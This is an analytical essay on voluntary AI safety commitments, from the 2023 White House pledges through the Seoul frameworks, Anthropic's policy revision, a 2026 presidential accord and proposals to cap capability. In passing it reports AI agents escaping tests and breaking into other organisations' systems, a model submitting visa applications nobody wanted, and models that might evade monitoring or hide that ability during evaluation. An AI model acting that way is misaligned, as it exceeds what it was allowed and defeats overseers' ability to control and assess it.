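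Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. They then checked what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%. The companies scored lowest on the promise to secure model weights, averaging 17%. Across the three indicators for this promise, the 16 companies had published enough evidence for about 8 of 48 possible points, and eleven companies scored zero.

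A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects against theft. Some of the eleven companies mostly don't develop models, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applied to them. The promises made in July also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they wouldn't have applied to a company whose models were less advanced.

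Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether OpenAI, despite its high score, would have done most of these things without promising anything. They blame the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor them. They recommend that companies publish a report within six months of making such promises, describing what they did about each one and whether they changed anything.

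### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the next set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. They included firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level.

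This commitment was more demanding than anything in the 2023 text and had a deadline, but each company chose its own thresholds. By late 2025 METR, the organization that investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. About eight of the twenty signers had therefore not clearly kept the easiest part of the promise, which was to publish one. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the summit, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and finished it in August.

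The frameworks were also thin. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. The scores for 2023 were much higher, but they measured whether companies had kept their promises rather than how good the frameworks were.

Only one alleged breach attracted much attention. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and it had labelled the first release "experimental". Google was therefore disputing how the promise applied, which is the milder kind of dispute in Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory. The other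 signers said little, perhaps because they could face the same complaint.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had published its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out levels of danger and the safeguards required at each, and Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. The policy did affect the company's decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter protections for a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

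In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy.

| | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training until they catch up | No general promise to pause alone |
| Strictest safeguards | Anthropic's own obligations | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Information for outsiders | Summaries of tests and safeguards | Regular risk reports, some with outside review, and a public list of safety goals |

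Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that no one would benefit if the company stopped training models while its competitors went ahead. Anthropic argues in its new policy that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, thought the change showed that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the technology. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

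Other companies had already left themselves room to relax their commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind's framework describes its measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole.

Anthropic announced the revision openly and gave its reasons, which is better than quietly ignoring the old text, but it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree. The promise to pause mattered only if the company's safeguards fell behind. Anthropic withdrew it when it began to look very hard to meet the higher requirements alone, which would have badly let down anyone relying on the promise.

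The same company kept a different promise that week, even though doing so hurt it considerably. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, though it said the deal contained similar limits. A company can evidently keep a commitment alone for a while, but a competitor may take the business.

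### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft did not sign. The commitment followed several incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' systems. The text has fewer than 400 words, according to the AFP report in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies would adopt "robust internal controls" overseen by internal teams, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to read the reports.

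NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps in some form. The outside auditor is probably the most useful part, and nearly all the specialists in the 2023 survey supported outside audits. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own controls may pass a company whose controls are weak.

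Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP who would punish a company that failed to comply, but added that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside". Musk, who had just signed, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

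In December the companies accepted dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- **by 31 December 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
- **by 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

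These commitments are closer to rules, because a company clearly either meets or misses a December 31 deadline to hire an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline to finish, and a company that only has to "aim" to hold a meeting can fail to hold it without breaking the commitment.

The government could do some checking itself, but its position is unclear. The Commerce Department's center for AI safety is supposed to be independent, but its staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes a separate federal framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models. If that is right, the government has more power over the companies than the accord suggests. But the administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell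 which models it covered.

It may also be hard to say what counts as a breach, as an early incident shows. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House task force first acted because a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The accord asks companies to make sure that their models don't hack other systems "in unintended ways". Filling in a public form may not count as hacking, even if nobody wanted the model to do it.

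### Why restraint is hard to keep alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each hold back or race. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better for the company.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Companies A and B both prefer holding back together (3 each) to racing together (1 each). But A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because, in effect, it did not want to hold back while others raced.

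Verification changes the result by making it harder to race in secret. Suppose B would start racing as soon as it caught A, leaving each with a payoff of 1. If the chance of catching A is *q*, A can expect 4 − 3*q* from cheating. This is less than the 3 it would get from keeping the agreement whenever *q* is above one third, so even fairly unreliable checks could be enough. But checks help only if each company expects the other to keep the agreement, because a company that expects its rival to race anyway still does better by racing.

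A law can remove that doubt. If racing always brings a penalty of 2, a company that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, and two companies that both race get −1 each, so holding back is better whatever the other company does. But a law needs verification too. If regulators catch only one offender in ten, the penalty has to be more than 10 to make holding back the better choice. The law also wouldn't bind a rival in a country without it.

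The companies' real preferences may be more favorable to restraint than those in the first table. An executive who believes a race could end in disaster might value racing alone at only 2, in which case the best response to a rival who holds back is to hold back too. Like the butcher and the baker, the companies would then mainly need common knowledge that both are willing to hold back, which a joint public promise could create.

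### What should a limit measure?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and they think every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

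They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for predicting its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that models assigned to the correct next fragment rose from about 37% to 47%.

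The measure has the advantage that laboratories already track it and can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomes the idea of shared measures, publishes Anthropic's own loss figures and agrees that people must not lose oversight of AI that improves itself. He objects to loss as the basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his comparisons of OpenAI's models:

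| Models compared | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. And if only pretraining had a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

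Kaplan's objections seem strong against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki had proposed other measurements too, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to what people fear, but they are harder to define, and a model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability during a test.

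The harder problem is that each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't compare or check the results, whereas scientists could independently check CFC-11. An outside evaluator could test every company's pretrained models on the same secret set of texts, measuring loss per character because companies split text into fragments differently. Kaplan wants evaluators to work inside the laboratories. Without some outside test like this, the companies could agree on a loss threshold and still not know whether a rival had passed it.

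### Do promises lead to law or delay it?

The companies that signed in 2023 said they would keep their promises until regulations covered the same issues, and the 2026 accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. Supporters can point to several promises that did become legal duties:

- **Testing.** In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
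- **Identifying AI content.** The 2023 signers promised tools that could recognize content their systems had made. A California law of 2024 requires large providers to offer one free of charge.
- **Safety frameworks.** Since January 2026, another California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework like those promised in Seoul and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

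The promises probably made these laws easier to pass, because companies that were already complying had less reason to oppose them. Anthropic endorsed the California law on frameworks. A year earlier, the state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

There is also evidence that voluntary commitments can delay regulation. In experiments published in 2019, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and officials about modest voluntary environmental programs. All three groups became less interested in strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry had joined. The 2026 accord could have the same effect, since it includes most of the leading American developers. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is stuck on. Reuters reported that the scientists who asked for an international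 body in October had already concluded that voluntary commitments were not enough. But voters who follow the issue less closely could easily think it was settled.

Both effects seem real, and which one is stronger depends on the promise. The promises that became law mostly require companies to publish or report information, or to provide a tool. Lawmakers have had much less success with promises not to do something. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor signed it only after lawmakers agreed to drop that ban. Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause were also promises of restraint, and no American law had made either promise binding by the time the companies withdrew them.

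Even California's law on frameworks lets companies decide what goes in them. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect without breaking the law. If lawmakers wanted such promises to last, they could require a delay before a weaker framework takes effect, or let a regulator reject it.
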